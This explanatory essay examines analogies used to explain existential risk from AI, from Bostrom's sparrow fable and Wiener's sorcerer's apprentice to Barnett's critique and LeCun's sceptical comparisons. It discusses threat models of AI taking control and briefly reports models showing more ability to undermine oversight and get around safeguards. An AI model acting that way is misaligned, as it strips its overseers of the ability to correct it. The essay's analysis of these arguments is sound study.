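# Analogies and metaphors for explaining existential risk from AI

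## The claim being explained and how analogies work

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Writers raised versions of the idea in the nineteenth century, and computer scientists, philosophers, executives and politicians argue about it today. The risk is hard to explain because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of that size, so speakers compare AI with things their listeners already know. People who worry about the risk compare AI with nuclear weapons, a pandemic, an alien or a tiger cub, while people who think the worry is overblown call it a tool, autocomplete or a parrot.

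Some of these comparisons are analogies, explicit claims that two things share a structure, so that what is true of one may be true of the other. An example is "AI resembles a new species arriving on Earth." Others are metaphors, which describe one thing in words that belong to another, often without making the comparison explicit. Most people who use the phrase "the AI arms race" no longer notice that it is a metaphor. A listener can judge either kind of comparison only by checking it against the argument it stands in for.

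### The argument in six claims

The case for existential risk from AI consists of six separate claims.

1. People may build AI systems far more capable than themselves. The usual name for the end point is superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.
2. Training may give such a system goals that nobody intended. Developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line; they train a large neural network and then study what it does, so they can miss what it has learned to pursue.
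3. A more capable party with different goals can take control from a less capable one. It needs no hatred of people, only a goal that human interference would obstruct.
4. The damage could be irreversible. Extinction plainly is, and a world in which people survive without any say over their future might be as well.
5. Competition pushes developers on. A company or government that fears the danger may still go ahead because it expects a rival to do so anyway.
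6. Collective action could prevent the catastrophe. Developers and governments could agree on limits, slow down together, or stop.

Experts dispute every one of these claims. A person can expect superintelligence within a decade and still doubt that its goals would go wrong, or accept both and think that people would notice in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts differ greatly on how likely this is. Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt AI development, put the chance of extinction above 90% if no aggressive policy response comes soon. Many researchers say something nearer 10%, and others think the scenario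 is too remote to plan for.

Speakers also often conflate extinction with permanent loss of control, which need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity, and that some leave humanity alive but marginal, with no way to reverse its situation. Speakers should not use predator and livestock analogies interchangeably, because the first suggests death and the second suggests survival without control.

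### Why a risk without precedent invites comparison

Most arguments about danger rely on past cases. For example, we can estimate how often dams fail by counting how many of those built have failed. The set of past cases behind such an estimate is called a reference class, and people don't agree on one for superintelligence. It might belong with new technologies, most of which people learned to live with, or with encounters between a stronger group and a weaker one, many of which ended badly for the weaker group. Choosing a class means comparing superintelligence to the cases in it, and that choice largely determines the answer.

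It is hard to explain AI systems directly, without comparisons, because their inner workings are hard to inspect. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes current AI models as akin to black boxes, which is itself a comparison. Listeners also have limited time, and six abstract claims in a row are hard to keep track of.

Comparisons help a listener picture a claim, and they sometimes serve as grounds for believing it. These two uses are easy to confuse. For example, a story about a genie can quickly explain the idea of a badly worded goal, but it is not evidence that AI developers will word their goals badly.

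### The parts of an analogy, worked through with sparrows

The familiar thing in a comparison is the source, and the unfamiliar thing being explained is the target. The mapping lists which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that matters to the point of the comparison. Irrelevant differences, such as the fact that owls have feathers and computers do not, don't count, however many there are.

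*The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), illustrates all four. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help. An elder called Pastus proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Scronkfinkle, a fretful sparrow, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming sounds very difficult and that they should start by finding an egg, which will be difficult enough. The flock flies off to search. The story ends with the two or three sparrows who stayed behind trying to work out how to tame owls, with none to practise on, and dreading the flock's return.

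| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| The sparrows | Humanity |
| The owl | A superintelligent AI system |
| Help with nests, the young, the old and the cat | The benefits people hope for from AI |
| Taming | Alignment: getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend |
| Pastus's plan to find an egg first | Building the system first and solving alignment afterwards |
| Scronkfinkle | People who want that order reversed |
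| The sparrows who stay behind | The few researchers working on alignment |
| Having no owl to practise on | Having no superintelligent system to test methods on |

The fable maps neatly onto the argument about AI, and the main inference it supports is about order. A weak party that brings in a strong one before learning how to control it is in trouble, however attractive the strong party's help is.

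Bostrom's sparrow fable differs most seriously from the AI case in where the danger comes from. Every listener knows that owls eat small birds, so Bostrom never has to argue that this owl would be dangerous. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a superintelligent system, so the claim that training may produce unintended goals needs its own support. Developers also have many more chances to influence their system than the sparrows have with the owl, because they shape what they build, while the sparrows can only find an egg.

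The fable has also become a weaker analogy since 2014, because researchers now have plenty of AI systems to practise on, including ones that surpass people at particular tasks. Someone defending the fable would answer that these systems are owlets, and that a method that works on an owlet may fail on a grown owl. That answer is reasonable, but the fable can't show whether it is true of AI.

The fable has no rival flock, so it cannot explain why developers who share Scronkfinkle's worries might continue anyway. A speaker who wants to explain competition needs a different analogy.

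### Structure-mapping: why relations carry an analogy

An analogy asserts that a pattern of relations from one domain also applies in another, according to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Most later work builds on this account, in which it hardly matters how many features the two things share overall. A story about birds can therefore explain software, even though the two have almost nothing in common.

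Gentner's first example is the statement that a battery is like a reservoir. The analogy works because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Whether both tend to be the same shape, such as a cylinder, does not affect its strength. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

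The theory makes this precise by sorting what a person knows about a domain into kinds. An attribute describes a single object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]. To interpret an analogy, a person first pairs up the objects and then follows three rules:

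- discard the attributes;
- try to keep the relations, substituting the target's objects for the source's;
- where relations compete, prefer those that belong to a connected system over isolated ones.

Gentner calls the last rule the systematicity principle. The comparison between the atom and the solar system shows why the theory needs it. The sun is more massive than a planet, and the sun is also hotter than a planet. The two statements have the same form, yet people carry only the first across to the nucleus and the electron. The reason lies in the physics of orbits, where

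$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_s a_s = m_p a_p$$

Here $F$ is the gravitational force, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the masses of the sun and planet, $a_s$ and $a_p$ are their accelerations, $R$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The force on each body is equally strong, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet circles the sun. The equation links mass, distance, force and motion, so a change in one changes the others. Temperature is not in the equation, so the mapping leaves it out. In the atom, electric charge replaces mass as the source of the force, but the electron is still the lighter body and the same pattern holds.

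Gentner uses the same distinction to separate analogy from other kinds of similarity. Another star system is literally similar to ours because it shares both attributes and relations. A sunflower looks like the sun but shares none of its relations, so the match is one of mere appearance, which Gentner says can explain little. Much popular imagery of AI also resembles its subject only in appearance. A metal skeleton with red eyes looks mechanical and dangerous, but it doesn't explain how a system would come to have harmful goals or why nobody could correct them.

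The sparrows do much better. In Gentner's notation the core of the fable would run roughly like this:

CAUSE[AND(STRONGER(owl, sparrows), CANNOT-CONTROL(sparrows, owl), PREYS-ON(owl, sparrows)), RUIN(sparrows)]

The weak point is PREYS-ON. Without it, the conclusion no longer follows, because a strong, uncontrolled but harmless owl ruins nobody. Listeners tend to fill in this kind of gap. *Analogy*, Gentner's 2025 survey of the field, describes how people project onto the target whatever belongs to the shared system in the source but is missing from the target. These projections, called candidate inferences, may be false, and a listener who doesn't check them can come away from the owl story believing that AI will be a predator. A careful listener checks whether an inference fits the structure of the comparison, whether it contradicts anything already known about the target and, where there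 is a practical goal, whether it bears on that goal.

A rich structure does not make an analogy true. Gentner's 1983 paper uses the example "heat is like water", in which a badly built house leaks heat as a punctured vessel leaks water. The comparison is systematic and useful, but physicists once took it further and wrongly believed that heat was a fluid.

Keith Holyoak, by contrast, defined analogy in 1985 as similarity with respect to a goal, so the purpose of the person making the comparison determines which parts count. According to Gentner, the rival theories have since converged on much of the mapping process, including the matching of relations. Holyoak's emphasis on purpose is still useful for arguments about AI, because speakers use the same source for different purposes. A tiger cub, for example, can illustrate how quickly something grows or how poorly its owner understands it.

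### The radiation experiments: people miss analogies until somebody points them out

People who can understand an analogy may still fail to notice it on their own. *Analogical Problem Solving*, by Mary Gick and Holyoak (1980), provides the classic evidence, from five experiments with students at the University of Michigan. The experiments used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

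One good answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People rarely think of this, and in Duncker's own work only 2 of 42 did, both after prompting. Gick and Holyoak first gave some of their students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from every side, each with mines that a large force would set off, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time.

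In the first experiment, the researchers told students to use the story as a hint. All ten students who read it found the converging-rays solution, three of them after a reminder to go back to the story, while none of the ten who read no story did. The results were less clear-cut with larger groups and a written test. Later experiments distinguished between having read the story and noticing that it applied.

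| What the students had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| Experiment II: fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| Experiment II: parade story, with a hint to use it | 49% of 45 |
| Experiment II: no story | 8% of 50 |
| Experiment IV: fortress story among two others, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| Experiment IV: fortress story among two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Experiment V: fortress story, before any hint | 43% of 37 |
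| Experiment V: the same students, after the hint | 76% of 37 |

The parade story tested Gentner's point about relations three years before Gentner published it. Its general also divides an army and sends it down many roads, and the wording is almost the same, but the goal is to put on a parade that the whole country can see. There is no enemy to defeat, and no mines threaten a large force. Changing the problem while keeping the solution the same reduced success from 76% to 49%.

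The fourth experiment matters most to anyone who uses analogies in public. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumour puzzle. After a one-sentence hint that an earlier story might help, 11 of 12 students solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had made the connection. Forgetting does not explain the gap, because the two groups recalled almost the same amount of the story, about 32 and 34 of its 43 elements. Twelve of the 15 said it had never occurred to them to use the stories.

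The paper's experiments also show two risks when people do apply an analogy. A poor analogy can lead them to an answer the facts rule out. In the first experiment, some students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines, and 80% of them proposed operating on the patient or pushing a tube through to the tumour, compared with 43% of the other students, although the puzzle rules out an operation. A good analogy can also stop people from looking for other answers. In the second experiment, 28% of students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, compared with only 2% of those who had the fortress story.

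Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* later repeated the comparison and again found that a hint significantly raised the number of analogous solutions. Reading two analogous stories may help people make the connection without a hint. Needham and Begg (1991) recount that Gick and Holyoak found this effect in 1983, but another team did not when a different experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface.

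Some psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary life. A 2015 study reported by Gentner addressed that objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a new situation that shared a film's underlying structure. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases by structure alone, at least within their own field.

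These experiments measured puzzle-solving and recall, not whether an analogy changed anyone's mind about a risk. The groups were often small, and the Michigan results rest on a single puzzle. Within those limits, the experiments suggest that a speaker who tells the fable of the sparrows should say that the owl is the AI system and that taming it means alignment. Listeners left to find their own comparison will probably recall whatever resembles AI on the surface, which in practice means other computers and robots from films.

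### A short chronology, from Butler to 2026

Writers used analogies to describe dangerous machines before computers existed. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He drew on Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, but replaced natural selection with people's choice of useful machines. He predicted that machines would succeed humanity and that people would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, probably in comfort.

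Butler also supplied a disanalogy. Machines cannot reproduce without human help, so they would have a reason to look after their keepers. Parts of the letter are comic, including a passage on a fertile union between two steam engines. But it ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is now impossible, human servitude has already begun. Butler reworked the material for the "Book of the Machines" in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited *Erewhon* when raising the prospect of losing control to machines, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes, although the machines in the novel never take over.

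In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew his comparison from magic rather than biology. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he would have drowned before finding it. People operating a machine that acts faster than they can follow are in the same position, because they may not know they should switch it off until it is too late.

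Wiener's other tales are about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener paired this with a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy, and with a war-gaming machine that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Wiener therefore set a condition for using such machines, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The genie of the *Arabian Nights* fits this argument less well because, as Wiener retells it, the genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees it, which illustrates malice rather than literal obedience.

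A more important limit of all the wishing stories is that somebody states a wish in words and the magic carries it out, whereas the modern worry about training is that a system may pick up a goal that nobody stated. Wiener's one piece of evidence from an actual machine was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener took this as proof that machines can escape the complete control of their makers. Wiener also compared the problem to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing a duller Roman master. A slaveholder wants both intelligence and obedience, and Wiener thought that nobody could have both in full.

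In 2014, Bostrom's fable of the sparrows shifted attention again, from how a wish is worded to whether the sparrows should find an owl before learning to tame it.

In 2023 such comparisons spread from specialist writing to headlines and parliaments. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five themes.

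Some of the 55 analogies describe what AI is, such as a brain, an alien, a god or a trick. Others describe how it works, as an agent, an evolutionary process or a "stochastic parrot", which recombines its training text without understanding it. A third theme is AI's relation to people, as a tool, an animal, a slave or a child of humanity. A fourth is what AI does, and includes comparisons to weapons, electricity and companions. The last is AI's side effects, and ranges from pollution to the driver of existential risk. Only a minority of the 55 concern extinction, so a person who warns about it is competing with dozens of other analogies already in use. According to the Institute for Law & AI review, such analogies can shape policy at five stages, from the invention of a technology to court rulings.

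Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suited to a purpose. This seems right for labels such as "frontier model", but an analogy that supports a prediction can be wrong, because the prediction can fail, as happened with the fluid theory of heat.

By 2026, people warning of existential risk from AI had begun to cite things AI systems had actually done, as well as fables. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since January 2025 models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* borrows its vocabulary from emergency response and treats loss of control as an incident that organisations should prepare to handle.

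In Gentner's terms, an AI incident is much closer to literal similarity than to analogy, because the source and target are both AI systems and share attributes as well as relations. The mapping between them takes few steps and is hard to dispute. An incident can show that a system pursued a goal its developers did not intend, or got around a safeguard. But people can report an incident only because they kept or regained control, so the claim that AI could cause irreversible damage still needs a separate argument.

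## Matching a comparison to one part of the argument

No single comparison can explain all six claims in the case for existential risk from AI, so a speaker has to pick a claim before picking a comparison. Speakers who skip this step often end up defending a claim they weren't talking about.

That happened to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Yudkowsky said that people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. This illustrates the third claim well, because the builders don't need to hate the ants to destroy them. But Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complained that Yudkowsky never argued that anyone could build superintelligent machines. That complaint concerns the first claim, so a comparison with ants couldn't have answered it.

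### Six steps for choosing a comparison

1. Name the component claim to convey, and write it as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. List several candidate sources, including dull ones.
3. Write out the mapping, with the relation that should carry over.
4. Write out the disanalogies and mark those that bear on the claim.
5. Look for an equally natural source that points the other way.
6. Tell the audience where the comparison stops.

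Possible comparisons for the second claim, that training may give a system goals nobody intended, include a genie that grants wishes literally, a pupil who learns to pass exams without learning the subject, and a company. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, has used the company comparison to point out that corporations consist of people yet often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want.

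The founders and staff can correspond to the developers, the sales targets and bonuses to the training signal, and the company's conduct to the system's behaviour. The causal relation is the same in both cases. Rewarding a measurable result encourages whatever produces it, including conduct that nobody involved would have chosen.

A company differs from an AI in many ways. Its employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, it moves at human speed, and a court can dissolve it. These differences matter a great deal to whether AI could take control, but they have little bearing on the claim about unintended goals. A more relevant difference is that a company's pursuit of profit surprises no one, because its founders wanted a profit. The comparison therefore works well for illustrating the side effects of pursuing a target, and less well for illustrating a goal that nobody foresaw.

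The fifth step is easy here, because Yann LeCun has already used the company comparison for the opposite purpose. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, argued on Twitter in 2023 that people could manage advanced AI through law, much as they manage corporations. Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* answered that LeCun overestimated how well the law has restrained companies, and one brought up the East India companies, which took over parts of the world. LeCun's use and Cotra's are both reasonable. A speaker who uses the comparison for Cotra's purpose can prepare for LeCun's reply at the sixth step by saying, for example, "Companies show how a target can produce behaviour nobody chose; whether we could restrain an AI system the way we restrain a company is a separate question."

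The table applies the first four steps to eight common sources. "Yes" means the source contains the relation the claim needs, "partly" means it does so only with an extra assumption, and "no" means nothing in the source corresponds to the claim. These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person might rate some of the sources one level higher or lower.

| Source | 1. Far more capable AI | 2. Unintended goals | 3. Taking control | 4. Irreversible damage | 5. Competition | 6. Collective action |
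|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal-minded genie | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Tiger cub or young chimpanzee | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human evolution | Partly | Yes, but disputed | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Arrival of aliens | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Company | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
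| Pandemic | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Climate change | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The first column is almost empty because stories about a stronger party start from the premise that it exists, will grow up, or will arrive. The claim that people can build far more capable AI is a forecast about a technology, so a speaker has to support it with evidence about that technology.

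Nuclear weapons and the tiger cub illustrate almost opposite parts of the argument. A warhead has no goals, so it can't illustrate unintended ones, but governments have raced to build warheads and have also agreed to limit them. A grown tiger can overpower its owner, which illustrates the third claim, but the harm is local and tiger owners aren't competing with each other. Explaining both loss of control and competition therefore takes two comparisons, and the speaker should say when they switch, or listeners may try to fit the tiger into the arms race. Using several comparisons also makes the audience less likely to think the whole case depends on any one of them.

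### Barnett's objection: why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

The fifth step responds to a complaint by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. His *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) collects ten comparisons used for AI risk, from Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice to the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that the problem is a bit like predicting how octopuses will think when octopuses don't exist yet and we can study only their ancestor, the sea snail. Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems but still leave listeners feeling they have a specific and credible model of one.

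He distinguishes three things an analogy can do:

- explain a concept that is new to the listener;
- put a picture in the listener's head;
- supply an example from a reference class, to help establish how often something happens.

He doesn't object to the first two as long as nobody treats them as arguments. The third can be an argument, but he considers it weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant examples, including those that evoke the wrong image.

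Barnett mainly objects that people choose analogies selectively. On Wiblin's podcast, Cotra had described people raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She said the animal may be cute and charming, and they may raise it with care, but it is fundamentally alien to them and "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid, and he suspects the retriever would have undermined her thesis. He likewise objects to comparing AI training with human evolution when one could compare it with how a person learns during a lifetime.

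Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee analogy conveys the logical possibility that a system could seem friendly and turn out otherwise. The analogy gives no reason to think this likely. One animal that turns on its keeper shows that careful raising can fail. To estimate how often it fails, we would need to know how other animals raised this way behaved. To apply that rate to AI, we would also need some reason to think that AI systems resemble the animals in the ways that matter.

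Barnett posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several people replied. He had described his own expectations, in which AI systems grow up inside human society and people inspect and select them, as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". David Manheim replied that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, one that makes a straight line seem simpler or safer than a curve or a jump. Manheim argued that because these systems don't exist yet, Barnett was also reasoning from familiar patterns without stating them, while an explicit analogy at least lets everyone see the argument.

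Chris Leong replied that few people are strong abstract thinkers and most need something concrete to hold on to, so people worried about AI would lose out if they alone gave up analogies. He suggested giving one comparison, then a plausible rival, and explaining why the first is better or where AI probably falls between the two. He also defended comparing AI to a chimpanzee. Many people already think of AI as a child that will turn out well if its makers treat it well, he argued, and the chimpanzee comparison helps them see that whether good treatment works depends on what is being raised.

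The distinction between possibility and plausibility still holds after these replies. None of them gives a reason to treat the chimpanzee as evidence about how likely misalignment is, and Leong uses the comparison only as a corrective, which requires only that misalignment be possible.

The charge of selective choice also holds, but only against comparisons used as evidence. A teacher explaining what a fever is will pick a patient who has one, and that isn't bias. But if the teacher then claims that most patients have fevers, how the patient was chosen matters a lot. Similarly, it is fair to use Cotra's chimpanzee to explain what misalignment would look like, but not as a forecast.

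I think Barnett's broader advice to rely much less on analogies would be about half right if it applied only to research papers and not to first conversations.

Manheim is right that any forecast about unbuilt systems is modeled on something familiar. But an argument can contain a metaphorical word without depending on the metaphor. Someone who extrapolates a trend can predict next year's figure, and everyone can check the prediction.

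Pairing one comparison with another is a good remedy if the second is a serious one. Leong praised the podcast for raising a rival view, in which AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that this was a weak version of what informed optimists believe. A weak rival makes the chimpanzee comparison look good. A fairer one to pair with it is the golden retriever, which people bred for friendliness over many generations, much as developers adjust a system towards the behaviour they want.

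### What selective citation does to an estimate

A comparison can count as evidence about likelihood only in Barnett's third use. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows why he asks for all the relevant cases.

Suppose somebody looks for every past case in which an organisation handed an important job to a system it did not fully understand. The search turns up eight cases, and five of them ended in serious harm. A simple way to estimate the chance of harm in the next case is Laplace's rule of succession. If $s$ of $n$ past cases ended in harm, then

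$$P(\text{harm in the next case}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule starts from ignorance. Before looking at any cases, it treats every possible rate of harm $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then weights each rate by how well it fits the cases and takes the average:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no cases at all the answer is one half, and as cases accumulate the answer moves towards the observed share.

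| Cases cited (all invented) | Harmful | Total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Three of the harmful ones only | 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| The three harmless ones only | 0 | 3 | 0.20 |
| All eight, plus four harmless cases from a wider class | 5 | 12 | 0.43 |

A worried speaker who cites three disasters gets 0.8, and a sceptic who cites the three happy endings gets 0.2, though every case they mention is real within the example. The formula has no term for omitted cases, so only the search can correct for them. Relying on a single analogy is the extreme form of this selection. One chimpanzee that attacks its owner gives 2/3 and one gentle retriever gives 1/3, so the choice of pet alone can double the estimate.

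Even honest people will disagree about whether the four extra cases in the last row belong in the reference class, since those cases may have involved systems that their owners understood fairly well. Manheim replied to Barnett that reference classes are always open to debate. The best a speaker can do is give the estimate under each reasonable class, here 0.43 and 0.60, and explain what the choice between them depends on.

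Even a complete list only supports an estimate for the kind of outcome it counted. A list of serious harms gives a chance of serious harm, and a claim about extinction would need a different argument. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and people arguing about superintelligence usually disagree about whether it does.

### Putting the sceptics' comparisons through the same steps

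Sceptics also choose comparisons selectively. Their comparison of AI to Google Maps is the easiest to assess. Wiblin described the reasoning behind it as being that people design tools to do what they want, and tools have never spun out of control and started behaving bizarrely. Sceptics who use the comparison are therefore denying the second claim. Cotra objected that a person decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code that makes it do so, whereas developers train AI systems. The comparison fails because this difference directly concerns the claim in dispute, but that doesn't show that the sceptics' position fails. Barnett noted that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had used the Google Maps comparison in 2012, before deep learning took off, and that it no longer represents how most informed optimists think.

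LeCun has compared AI with ballpoint pens. A pen writes whatever its owner wants, and most people would think it silly to blame the pen. The comparison works fairly well for worries about people misusing AI to write something harmful, but it is useless for loss of control, because a pen has no goals and doesn't become more capable. Listeners accept that pens are harmless before the argument starts, much as the owl's danger is taken for granted in the fable of the sparrows.

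His more recent comparison, with the printing press, is better. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribes in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun likened limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the use of the press in the fifteenth century. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he added that large language models spread knowledge but do not generate it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The press is a fair source for one side of the sixth claim, that collective limits have drawbacks and that authorities who restrict a technology may be protecting their own position. But a press doesn't choose what to print, so the comparison fits less well the more AI systems act on their own. LeCun was mostly arguing about who should have access to AI, and quoting him as an answer to loss of control stretches the comparison further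 than he did.

On the same occasion LeCun pointed out that email had brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too. This comparison is about recovery, so it bears on the fourth claim. People could fix spam because the first wave of it left them alive and in control of their mail servers. The comparison should reassure only those who already think AI failures will be like spam, because it can't settle whether the first serious failure could be final.

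LeCun has also directly stated the claim behind many of his comparisons. In 2016, he said that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes (Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). In a 2023 conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he called it very improbable that people could be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to design good objectives for them. The second version is more useful because people can dispute it without discussing cars. It leaves open whether designing a good objective is the same problem as getting a trained system to adopt it. Nobody has shown that a good objective would constrain a system regardless of what the system learned to pursue, the way brakes stop a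 car regardless of its engine.

The comparison with cars can also support the opposite conclusion. Manufacturers left out safety features that engineers could have fitted, and sold cars for decades before seat belts became standard. A sceptic can correctly reply that the industry did eventually add them. The argument then moves to the fourth claim, about whether there would be time to do the same with AI.

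Some comparisons concern only when and what to regulate. Gizmodo reported that LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airliners before they were invented. François Chollet, an AI researcher, compared limits on the size of AI models with limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in a chip, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Chollet's comparison works if a larger model is merely more of the same thing, as a larger database is, but not if size brings new and dangerous abilities. Both comparisons bear on the sixth claim and assume a view of the first.

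Unlike pens and presses, electricity and "normal technology" serve as reference classes for AI. Electricity spread slowly and changed nearly every industry, and societies learned to handle its dangers along the way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise the idea and treat AI as a normal technology, a new tool whose effects will arrive gradually. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens objects to their move from "the impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal", because a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

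That objection seems correct but limited. Gradual arrival doesn't make AI normal, but it would still matter for the fourth and sixth claims, since people can correct more mistakes in decades than in weeks. Speed is irrelevant to the second claim, because a system could acquire an unintended goal slowly.

### The objection that "AI is different" disposes of every precedent

Someone who rejects comparisons of AI to pens, presses, cars and electricity in turn may look evasive. *But AI is different* (2026) turns this suspicion into an argument by observing that sceptics who offer a precedent nearly always get the same reply, that AI is different. If they suggest that people could perhaps control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they are told that enslaved people had human goals and limited power. Sceptics also argue that present systems show no sign of improving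 themselves without limit, because physical computing power holds them back. The reply is that a smarter system would find a way around the bottleneck.

The essay describes three moves that make such answers available every time. The first places superintelligence outside any sample of past cases. The second assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The third gives the future system whatever feature the argument needs, which a defender can always do because nobody has specified the system in detail. The author concludes that the premise is philosophical, that no observation can strengthen or weaken it, and that this explains why well-informed people looking at the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism, that the case put forward by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares is functionally unfalsifiable.

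A reader named Vivek S replied to *But AI is different* in May 2026 that history also has limits. Electricity, television and the telephone didn't automate all human mental work, but he thought it would be dubious to conclude from this that AI can't, since there is a much clearer mechanism by which it might. He saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for questions such as how likely human disempowerment is, and he thought people should hold their conclusions humbly.

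Both sides have a point, and the fourth step of the procedure helps to separate them. "AI is different" is a complete answer only when the speaker names a relation in the precedent that does not hold for AI and shows that the reassuring conclusion depended on it. Cotra's answer to Google Maps meets this standard because the comparison relied on somebody having written out the system's behaviour. "A superintelligence would find a way" does not meet it as it stands, because it could be said against any precedent. The speaker would also have to say which obstacle the superintelligence would overcome, how, and what observation would count against the prediction.

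Frightening precedents have to meet the same standard. If AI is too unlike electricity for the history of electricity to be reassuring, a comparison with chimpanzees may also be too weak to justify alarm. People who call AI unprecedented and then cite a precedent should explain why that one still applies. Sometimes they can, since a tiger and an AI system might share the relevant relation even if a power station doesn't.

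The essay also relies on a selected analogy. To show that abstract arguments predict badly, it quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Russian revolutionaries, who debated fiercely about Russia's future but missed what people now think matters most for economic development. The physicist Leo Szilard would be an equally natural example on the other side. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anybody produced one. Neither example is a fair test, which would require collecting many abstract predictions and counting how many came true.

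### Leaving an exchange of rival comparisons

Two sides can trade comparisons for a long time. One brings up chimpanzees, the other answers with golden retrievers, and they move on to aliens and telephones. One way out is to grant what the other person's comparison shows, ask which of the six claims it bears on, and then argue about that claim without using either comparison.

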